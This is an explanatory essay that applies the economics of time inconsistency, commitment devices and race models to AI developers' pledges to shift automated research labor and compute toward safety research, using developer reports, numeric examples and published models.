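# Time inconsistency in promises to redirect future AI research labor to safety

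## What do developers promise, and what is time inconsistency?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems now use those systems to do part of their own research. As that part grows, a company can steer more of its research by reassigning machines instead of hiring people. Some people have proposed that developers promise now to turn much of this labor toward safety at crunch time, the period when AI systems do most AI research and their capabilities approach a dangerous level. Such a promise is a reallocation pledge. A developer can make one in good faith and still prefer to break it at crunch time, even if everything has gone as it expected. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

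The pledge concerns the balance between safety research and capability research. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a system) and testing. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more.

### How much of the research AI systems do

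OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff divide work with agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on a computer with little supervision. At the start of the year agents mainly wrote code, and they have since done more coding, troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output, and people still set the priorities. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor.

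Running time is a poor measure of work done because agents often fail. OpenAI addressed this in a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, which make up much less than all the research at OpenAI. The company also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise could reflect different assignments as well as better agents. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and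 serves models.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a different measure. It estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human only supervises. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, sorted them into a hierarchy, and had Claude models investigate and grade how far AI had automated each kind. The share had been under 1% in February, and no kind of work had reached full autonomy. The 26% figure deserves some caution because Claude did the grading, but grading error alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

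How much this speeds up the research is disputed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speedup. The speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the speedup to AI, arguing that Anthropic would have had strong reason to expand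 its research computing at the same time.

### Compute and its three uses

Tadepalli's objection turns on how research labor and compute (the computing capacity of specialized chips) work together. Researchers, human or AI, think of ideas and write the code to test them; compute runs the tests. Either is only as useful as the other allows. One version of this relation, which Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes progress in AI software proportional to

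(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling labor while compute stays fixed raises the rate of progress by about 46%, and doubling both doubles the rate. The exponents are rough, but the diminishing returns to labor without extra compute do not depend on their exact values.

A developer needs compute both to run AI researchers and to run their experiments. It can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, and every copy works on whatever the developer assigns. A promise about automated research labor is therefore largely a promise about compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

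A developer has three uses for its compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of the choice among them, lists capability research, safety research and service to customers, and writes their shares as

x + s + i = 1,

where *x* is the share for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for customers. Every chip-hour goes to exactly one use. Gan's reference scenario puts 50% into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into customers; these are assumptions for the model, and no developer has reported them. The picture of one divisible stock does match how Anthropic describes its own compute in a filing that Gan quotes: "a single, fungible pool," for which demand has historically exceeded supply.

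More compute for safety research must then come from serving customers or from capability research. If it comes from serving customers, the developer serves them less, but new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, the schedule slips. Gan assumes that research pace rises with the square root of compute, so a developer that moved half its capability compute to safety would continue capability research at about 71% of its previous pace. That slowdown is much less than half, but it is enough to matter with a competitor close behind.

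Developers can also move compute between uses quickly. On August 7, 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the compute going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the compute Astra lost. A developer that pledges to redirect compute to safety research can therefore do so within days, but it can reverse the change just as fast.

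Anthropic measured how it divided its AI research and development compute during one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. Safety work used about 6% and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish such figures, along with measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents.

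Both percentages are shares of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research used 73% of a developer's compute, 6% of research compute would be about 4.4% of all its compute. The 5% in Gan's scenario is already a share of all compute, and would be about 9% of research compute alone. Anthropic's two figures can't be added together, because the first classifies compute by purpose and the second by how far AI drives the work. An AI agent running a safety experiment might count toward both.

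Even when it is clear what total the 6% is a share of, the figure is an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, IT之家 reported, so a large, busy team could still use few chips. The argument for counting compute anyway is that outsiders have a better chance of checking it. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

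### The parts of a pledge

The pledge "When AI becomes dangerous, we will put 30% of our resources into safety" settles very little, though it sounds definite. A usable pledge has to state who is promising, what quantity they are promising and out of what total, when the commitment starts, how long it lasts, and who checks that it is kept.

The promiser may be a company, or only its current chief executive, who may leave before crunch time. A regulator might also impose the share that goes to safety, as in the model by Gan. That share may be of compute, money or working time. Gan mentions a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute. A developer could meet one of these standards and miss the other. OpenAI has published a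 tally of workweeks, in which contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% from January through September 2026, as EconoTimes reported. This growth rate doesn't show what fraction of OpenAI's research is safety work, or whether the compute behind that work grew at all.

The choice of total matters most when the total is growing, and developers' compute is growing very fast. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, a promise of 20% of the compute it holds today will amount to 5% of its compute after one year and 1.25% after two. If it instead promises 20% of whatever it holds at the time, the promised amount will quadruple every year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was of the first kind, because it covered 20% of the compute the company had secured up to that date.

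The shift to safety may start on a calendar date or at a level of capability. The promise should also state a duration, because a developer could devote a high share of its AI labor to safety for a month and then cut that share. The value of the work depends on when in the period the developer does it. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so the same compute protects more if the developer uses it early. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators from several organizations and let them monitor measures like its compute figures. Evaluators checking a promise this way would still have difficulty telling safety research from capability research.

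A developer that makes a reallocation pledge is promising labor that does not yet exist. It has not trained the models that would do the work, or bought or rented most of the chips they would run on. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that can advance the field under human supervision by March 2028. According to its September report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents successfully completed in the preceding six months still involved at least one human intervention. Nobody yet knows how much a given share of research compute will accomplish at crunch time.

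A company that pledges cash can hand it over immediately, but a developer cannot yet hand over future research labor, so it gives up nothing when it makes the promise. It has to give something up only later, when the labor exists and other teams want it. OpenAI observes that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. The reverse is also true, so the system that a developer has promised to safety research will be able to work on the next product.

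### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for the planner when it is made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

Suppose an employee decides in January to put half of a December bonus into a pension. The decision is easy because the employee doesn't have the money yet. In December the bonus arrives in the expected amount, but there are presents to buy and a trip to pay for, and the employee now prefers to spend all of it and start saving next year. The employee knew about the bonus and the expenses in January, and the only change is that the sacrifice is now immediate instead of eleven months away.

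Time inconsistency can also arise without impatience. A government that wants companies to invent new drugs promises each inventor a patent, a period in which nobody else may sell the drug. Once a company has paid to develop a drug, the government could help patients by letting every manufacturer copy it. The promise has already encouraged that drug's invention, and keeping it now only keeps the drug's price high. Even a perfectly patient government would be tempted to break the promise, held back mainly by concern for what the next inventor will expect. Companies can foresee this temptation, and they will not invest if they think the government will give in.

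A reallocation pledge can go wrong in both ways. The burden comes later, as with the employee's pledge. And like the patent, the pledge may have served the developer's purpose before it falls due, if it has already won the trust of staff or regulators.

Time inconsistency is different from lying. A developer that never meant to keep its pledge wants the same thing when it makes the pledge and when the pledge comes due, and hides it. Outsiders may see the same promise and breach in both cases. But a sincere developer that foresees being tempted to break its pledge has a reason to let others bind it, while a liar has every reason to avoid being bound. How a developer responds to an offer of binding constraints is therefore some evidence of its intentions.

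A developer may also be justified in changing its plan if it learns at crunch time that the safety research it promised to fund does not work, or that the danger is much smaller than it feared. But if it would have made the same promise had it known the new fact at the start, it is using that fact as an excuse to break the promise.

Losing a race is also different from time inconsistency. A rival may reach dangerous capabilities first, so that the developer's pledge never comes due or no longer makes much difference, even though the developer was always willing to keep it. Competition produces time inconsistency only if the developer expected that competition when it made the pledge. For example, a developer might make the pledge expecting a rival to be six months behind at crunch time, find that the rival is six months behind, and no longer be willing to accept the delay that keeping the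 pledge would cause.

### Commitment devices

Someone who foresees such a change of mind can act before it happens. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or penalizes choosing it. The employee can instruct the payroll office in January to send half the bonus straight to a pension fund that pays nothing out before retirement. A government can write patents into law and leave courts to enforce them against its successors. A promise is binding when the promiser cannot break it or would lose more than it gains by doing so, and at crunch time the gain from breaking a reallocation pledge could be very large. Possible ways to bind a developer include public pledges that put its reputation at stake, compute set aside under someone else's control, money that it forfeits on breach, independent decision-makers, and law backed by outside audit. A device strong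 enough to stop a developer from giving in to temptation may also stop it from changing course for a good reason, so the device's designers may add an escape clause, a provision written in advance that allows departure under stated conditions or in return for a stated penalty.

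## Why would a sincere developer change its mind at crunch time?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety plans that they will rely more on AI systems for safety work as those systems improve. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, thought the most likely way for such plans to fail was that the companies would never move much AI labor from capability research to safety. She said in an October 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that they had made no real claims about what fraction they would move, and that they would be under tremendous pressure from competitors. A company with AI labor equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might use only 0.1% of it, the equivalent of 100 people, for safety. Cotra's informed guess raises a question that economists have studied since the 1950s: why would someone who makes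 a plan in good faith drop it when everything has gone as expected?

### The economic theory

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who chooses the best plan for spending a fixed sum over time and is free to reconsider it later. Strotz showed that the person will generally abandon the plan even if income and desires turn out exactly as expected. This happens because people weight a future pleasure by how far away it is, and the weights of different dates can change relative to each other as the dates come closer. The weights stay in proportion only if the person discounts at a constant rate, so that a pleasure *t* years away gets the weight *k*^*t* for some fixed number *k*. Each year then always counts *k* times as much as the year before it, and the person confirms the old plan at each review.

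According to Strotz, someone who foresees the change of mind has two options. One is to precommit, using what is now called a commitment device. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan that one would carry out. He thought people would precommit far more often if they were more certain of their future tastes and opportunities.

Strotz's planner changes course because of how people weigh time. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a planner without this quirk can face the same problem. In their model, everyone agrees on the government's goals and the government knows the effects of its actions, yet it gets worse results by taking the best action at each moment than by following a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. Once houses stand there, the government does best to protect them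 with dams and levees. It can announce that it will never build any, but people who understand its position will put up houses anyway, and the government will then build the levees.

The trouble comes from people acting early on what they expect the government to do later. A planner choosing the whole plan at the start takes account of this influence, which is the product

(response of early decisions to expected later policy) × (effect of early decisions on welfare).

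By the time the planner sets the later policy, the early decisions have already been made, so the planner has no reason to count the term for that policy's influence on them. The plan survives only if the term was zero to begin with. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the problem "is not due to myopia", since the planner considers the entire future at every step.

When a developer pledges to reallocate labor, the later policy is how much labor it moves to safety at crunch time. The early decisions include a researcher choosing to join the company and an official choosing to trust it.

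### A numerical example

These numbers are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units. Suppose the developer gains B = 4, in recruits and goodwill from officials, if people believe its promise. Suppose also that moving labor to safety at crunch time loses it C = 8 in progress and revenue, but lowers its own expected losses from unsafe AI by D = 6. The table gives the developer's total gain in each case.

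| | Others believe the promise | Others do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reallocates | 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Developer does not reallocate | 4 | 0 |

In either column, the developer gets 2 more by not reallocating. Observers who know these numbers can predict this, so they don't believe the promise, and the developer ends up with 0. If something binds the developer to reallocate, observers believe the promise and the developer ends up with 2, so it is worse off when it is free to choose.

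Any penalty above 2 is enough to make the promise credible again. With a penalty of 3, if others believed the developer, it would get 4 − 3 = 1 by breaking its word and 2 by keeping it, so it would keep the promise and never incur the penalty.

More generally, the promise is worth making but not worth keeping whenever

D < C < B + D,

which here means a cost between 6 and 10. If reallocating cost less than 6, the developer would do it without being bound. If it cost more than 10, the developer would not make the promise even if others were sure to believe it. Within the range, the penalty needed is just over C − D, and C − D is always smaller than B. A developer that needs to be believed can therefore afford to put a large enough penalty at stake.

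Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found the same ranking of outcomes for a government that controls inflation. In their model, surprise inflation does some good, for instance by reducing unemployment, while inflation itself is costly. The government's cost in each period is

(*a*/2) × (inflation)² − *b* × (inflation − expected inflation),

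where *a* and *b* are positive numbers. If the government takes expectations as given, its best choice is inflation of *b*/*a*. The public foresees this, so there is no surprise, and the government bears a cost of *b*²/2*a* for nothing. A binding rule of zero inflation would bring the cost down to 0. If the public expected zero and the government inflated anyway, the cost would be −*b*²/2*a*, which is better still. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, these costs are 2, 0 and −2, spaced exactly like the developer's gains of 0, 2 and 4.

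Barro and Gordon also asked whether fear of losing credibility could replace a binding rule. They assumed that the public responds to cheating by expecting high inflation for one period, which causes the government a loss equal to its gain from cheating. Because the loss comes a period later, the government discounts it, so the fear can sustain only a rule less ambitious than zero inflation. Even that depends on the government facing the same public repeatedly, whereas a developer may go through crunch time only once.

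The argument that a developer should want to be bound also assumes that observers are well informed. Suppose they believe that a developer free to break its promise will keep it with probability *q*, and they reward that developer with 4*q*. A bound developer nets 2, so a developer prefers to be bound only if *q* is below one half. If recruits and officials are more trusting than that, the developer does better unbound and has little reason to volunteer for a stricter promise until they grow skeptical.

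### Causes of the reversal

The example depends on the developer receiving the benefits of its promise before it has to fulfill it. A researcher who joined because of the pledge may already have spent years improving the company's models, and an official who trusted it may have let a chance to regulate pass. The developer keeps these gains even if it breaks the promise, but it can lose others, since researchers can quit and officials can turn hostile. If breaking the promise would forfeit more than 2 of the 4 units of benefit, the developer would honor it, so the reversal requires that at least half of the benefit be irreversible.

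Moving labor to safety also sacrifices more capability progress as the labor becomes more productive. Gan's scenario assumes that a given amount of compute produces capability research ten times as fast at the end of an 18-month period as at the start. The same AI systems might improve just as much at safety research, but Gan's baseline does not include that, and his companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), observes that nobody knows how productive safety research is. Even an equal improvement would not remove the temptation. If C and D both grew tenfold, to 80 and 60, the gain from breaking the promise would rise from 2 to 20, and a penalty of 3, fixed years earlier, would be far too small to deter the developer.

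Delaying new products adds to the cost of keeping the promise. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, or about $3.9 billion a month, according to Fortune (2026). Delaying a new model would cost the company only part of that, because customers would keep paying for existing models. But even a modest part would be a large sum, and the delay could last for months. In Gan's scenario, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays the final level of capability by 4.1 months. Rivals make any delay more expensive, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition draws both human and AI labor away from safety research.

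A developer that foresaw that labor would be expensive and revenue available learns nothing new when the cost C turns out to be 8. These pressures matter because they push C above D, where the developer is tempted to break its promise. But a cost that nobody expected might justify revising the promise.

Present bias, an extra preference for whatever comes immediately, can reverse a plan even when nobody else's trust is at stake. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, modeled it by giving the present a weight of 1 and later periods the weights

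βδ, βδ², βδ³, …,

where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, which is less than 1, marks down everything that is not immediate. This pattern, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, approximates the way people and animals discount delayed rewards in experiments. Laibson drew one illustrative curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99.

Suppose β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Reallocating still costs 8 but now lowers the developer's own later losses by 10, so the benefit exceeds the cost. A year before crunch time, both amounts are in the future, and the developer values the plan at 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2. At crunch time the cost is immediate but the benefit is still in the future, so the value falls to 0.6 × 10 − 8 = −2. The temptation is as large as in the main example, but this developer would want to be bound even if nobody were watching.

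The remedy can differ too. In Laibson's model, people protect their savings by holding assets that take one period to turn into cash. Kydland and Prescott similarly suggested a two-year delay before changes to economic policy rules take effect. If a developer had to wait one period before dropping its pledge, present bias would no longer lead it to do so, because the cost and the benefit would both be in the future when it decided. The delay would do little in the main example, where the benefit of 6 is smaller than the cost of 8 however far ahead the developer decides, unless it gave others time to withdraw their trust. A two-year wait would also be longer than Gan's entire 18-month scenario.

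A penalty has to come promptly to have its full effect on a present-biased developer. If the developer pays at once, a penalty above 2 is enough to keep it to its promise. If it pays a period later, it counts the penalty at only 0.6 of its value, so the penalty has to exceed about 3.3. An ordinary contract may not be able to impose such a penalty. Laibson notes that American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that exceeds the other side's likely loss, and it is hard to say what an outsider loses when a developer cuts its safety research.

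A company, like any group, can show present bias even if none of its members do. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) give the example of two people who each discount at a constant rate, one multiplying tomorrow's benefits by 0.8 and the other by 0.5, and who choose whichever option has the larger combined value. Offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 19.5 and take the 10 now. If both options are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait. When the day arrives, they change their minds and take the 10. Jackson and Yariv mention company boards, whose members differ in age and investments, as groups that face this problem. The reversal depends on the group giving its members equal weight each time it decides. A board that kept using the discounted values from its first vote would stick to its plan.

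The people in charge may also change. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest always divides the income from an estate, and the oldest dies each year. Each new head of the family may divide it differently, so the current one may want to put the estate in an irrevocable trust. A founder who puts D at 10 would keep a promise that requires giving up 8, while a successor who puts it at 6 would not. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration for a public share offering, which would bring in owners who had no part in its earlier promises. Governments also change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a 2023 American requirement for developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government disappeared after a change of administration.

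Time inconsistency strictly concerns a single planner, and a new chief executive is a different planner. But the company made the promise, and outsiders deal with the company. If they expect its leaders to change before crunch time, they will discount the promise from the day it is made.

### A kept promise can still be too small

So far the example has included only the developer's own gains and losses. But if unsafe AI does serious harm, most of it will fall on other people. Suppose that reallocation lowers total expected losses by 60, of which the developer's share is still 6. Economists call the other 54 an externality, an effect on people who have no part in the decision.

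An externality can lead the developer to promise too little even if it never changes its mind or breaks its word. Suppose it lost 12 by reallocating labor. If its promise were binding and everyone believed it, the developer would get 4 + 6 − 12 = −2, so it would make no promise, and society would miss a gain of 60 − 12 = 48. When the developer did make a promise, it would tend to choose too small a safety share, because it counts only a tenth of the benefit of each extra bit of safety research.

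Time inconsistency doesn't require a conflict between the planner and everyone else. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that complaints about government are unsurprising when citizens have conflicting goals. Economists were surprised by Kydland and Prescott's finding that time inconsistency remains a problem even if all households are identical.

A penalty for breaking promises can address only one of the two problems, because it has no effect on a developer that never made a promise. Liability for harm could help with both, since it raises D. If the law made the developer bear 20 of the 60, the developer would be willing to reallocate at a cost of 12, and would still be willing at crunch time.

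### When the developer keeps its promise anyway

If observers can see that D is larger than C, they can believe a developer's promise to maintain its safety standards even without outside enforcement, because the developer will want to keep it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* therefore goes too far in claiming that even a company that wants to develop AI safely cannot make this promise credibly without such enforcement.

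Nobody knows how often this will be true. No experiment has measured B, C, D or present bias for an AI developer. Gan's model does not measure the temptation either, because it assumes that allocations are enforceable and that the developer has no private objective. The nearest experimental evidence comes from laboratory subjects making much simpler choices than executives dividing research compute with billions of dollars at stake. Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose between streams of payments for others who discounted the future differently; three quarters showed present bias and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. They also cite experiments in which many people were consistent when deciding for themselves.

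A developer might keep its promise because it cannot sell unsafe models. If customers or regulators would reject a model without the promised safety work, skipping that work brings in less revenue. C might fall from 8 to 5, and reallocating would be worth 6 − 5 = 1. This incentive applies only to dangers that buyers notice and care about. Customers may reject a model that leaks their data or makes costly mistakes, but a model could satisfy them and still pose the dangers the pledge was meant to address.

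A visible accident could have the same effect by raising D. If leaders came to believe that safety research would spare the company losses of 9 instead of 6, they would go ahead at a cost of 8. A warning sign may be enough to prompt some action, as it was when OpenAI restricted work on Astra. But OpenAI gave up less by doing that than it would by keeping a reallocation pledge, since other models could use most of the freed compute. An accident also raises D only if leaders expect safety research to help. If they doubt it will, they may respond in some other way.

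Staff who believe in the promise can supply the penalty themselves. No outside device is necessary if breaking the promise would drive away enough researchers, or trouble the leaders' consciences enough, to create a penalty greater than 2. The threat of resignations is probably strongest while the company depends on its researchers, and losing them may hurt much less by crunch time, when AI systems will be doing most of the research.

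A developer can also follow Strotz's advice on consistent planning and promise only what it will later want to do. Suppose the developer gives up 3 by making a shift half as large and lowers its losses by 4, because the first safety projects are the most useful and the first chips moved are the easiest to spare. It would make this shift at crunch time without being bound. Cotra similarly hopes that companies will raise the safety share of their AI labor gradually. She told 80,000 Hours that any plan requiring a large corporation to change course suddenly faces "big headwinds", so a company that has been stepping up its safety work is more likely to complete the shift. But a modest promise produces less safety research. If everyone's losses are ten times the developer's own, the half-size shift lowers them by 40, compared with 60 for the full one.

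## Does binding one developer help if its rivals stay free?

In the earlier example, a penalty above 2 was enough to make the developer keep its promise. But the rivals' behavior was fixed in that example, and the cost C = 8 already included the pressure they created. Real rivals may change their behavior in response to what the developer does.

Time inconsistency is a conflict between one developer's preferences at two dates, so it could arise even if there were only one AI company. A race is a conflict between several developers at the same date, and it could arise even if none of them had promised anything, because each would rather keep going whatever the others do. A penalty for breaking promises changes what the promiser gains by reneging, but it affects rivals only if the promiser's conduct gives them a reason to act differently.

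### The example with a rival

Suppose the developer has one rival with the same choice and the same numbers. Each company gains D = 6 from its own reallocation, as before, and another 7 if the other reallocates, because a disaster at either company would hurt both. Both have already received the goodwill B = 4 by crunch time, so the table leaves it out. The cost C is 8 if the rival does not reallocate. If the rival does, C could fall to 5 or rise to 9.

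| | Rival does not reallocate | Rival reallocates, C = 5 | Rival reallocates, C = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reallocates | 6 − 8 = −2 | 7 + 6 − 5 = 8 | 7 + 6 − 9 = 4 |
| Developer does not reallocate | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If C falls to 5, the developer gets 1 more by keeping its promise when the rival keeps its own, so neither company has a reason to break its promise if it expects the other to keep theirs. But if each expects the other not to reallocate, neither will, because a company that reallocates alone loses 2. Binding one developer is enough to prevent that outcome, because the rival can see that the developer will reallocate and does best to do the same.

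If C rises to 9, a company whose rival reallocates gets 4 by reallocating too, but 7 by carrying on. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, because each company prefers to carry on even though both would get 4 if they reallocated together and 0 if neither did. Binding one developer makes that developer safer, but its rival still carries on and gets 7. Even if both companies had promised to reallocate, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 3, instead of 2, to make them keep it.

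C might fall because much of the cost of slowing down is what rivals take in the meantime, such as customers and staff. It might rise because a slowed rival puts a decisive lead within reach. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a model of competing labs, derives a condition that separates similar cases. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and each also has a stake that it keeps whether or not it wins, provided there is no disaster. Starting from an even race among N labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down too if

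prize ÷ stake > N × (N − 2),

and makes them speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is 0, so the rival always slows. With three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times the stake, and with four, more than 8 times. When a competitor slows, the remaining labs are likelier to win and so have more to lose in a disaster, which favors caution. But in a crowded race each lab starts with a small chance of winning, and speed buys more extra chance as the odds get closer to even. Gan's main scenario has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, right on the boundary, and nobody has measured the ratio for the real industry.

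### What one developer's restraint achieves

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. It also warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead (2026) quotes both remarks in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and agrees that a single lab's pause would accomplish little.

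Models of AI races offer some support. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) had each developer decide how much safety to give up for speed, and showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) added market structure to this kind of model and found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In both models the companies decide only once, so none can watch a rival and respond.

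Gan's model puts numbers on restraint by one lab. Three identical labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research, with the safety share fixed at 5%, and a disaster at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5. To accept one more month of delay, a racing lab demands a cut in cumulative hazard (the danger of disaster added up over the whole period) of at least

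N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the contest rewards speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. A common rule that set one pace for all three labs would accept the month for only 0.25%. Some lab wins the prize whatever the common pace, so the rule has no reason to chase it.

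When the three labs race, they put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one lab adopts the rule's very low research share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. If the other two had stayed at 50%, Gan's formula would give about 61%, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab's own slowdown.

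These percentages describe a scenario. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project and set κ so that racing labs would choose 50%. If the chance of catastrophe under racing were 25%, the common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

A reallocation pledge would usually require much less than near-total restraint, so a lab that made one might give up only a little of its chance of leading. Suppose one lab halves its capability research while its rivals stay at 50%. Gan's formulas imply that its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 27%, and the industry's chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 72%, before counting any benefit from extra safety research. The lab's expected payoff drops by only about 1%, because its better chance of surviving nearly offsets its lower chance of winning. The loss would be larger if the danger were lower, and Gan's payoffs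 exclude revenue from customers.

The model can't be used to test Anthropic's warning about careless rivals because it assumes all labs are equally careful. If the lab likely to take the lead were much more reckless, one developer's restraint could raise the total danger. But Felstead points out that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right, so a developer that relies on this argument should be able to show how its safety work is better.

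### Can a leader slow down first?

A developer that is ahead can give up some of its lead without falling behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above it. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, which means holding capabilities back so that safety can catch up.

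When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate danger, racing and pacing can each sustain itself, as when C falls to 5 in the example. At high danger, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Two companies that start level at the safety threshold do better by pacing together than by racing forever if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β),

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth they would get by racing.

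Under the pacing strategy, a leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A leader can therefore hold back in this model, but its rival keeps racing until it has closed the gap. Fudenberg and Koh also found pacing harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a company that abandons the strategy can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

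Neither company in their model can turn its labor into safety research, because the threshold rises on its own. But faster safety progress does favor pacing in the model, so a developer that reallocated labor and published the results might make its rivals more willing to slow down. In Gan's model, by contrast, when safety research becomes 25% more productive, racing labs raise their capability share from 50% to 61%, because better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the labs had not sped up.

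In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants racing an opponent chose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe play emerged from early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind. A leading developer that slowed down might ease that fear in its rivals, but if it lost its lead, it might start taking risks itself. The experiment is only a rough guide to how companies behave, because they have boards and investors and the participants did not.

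### Conditional promises

Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if their rivals did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Anthropic has since written that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

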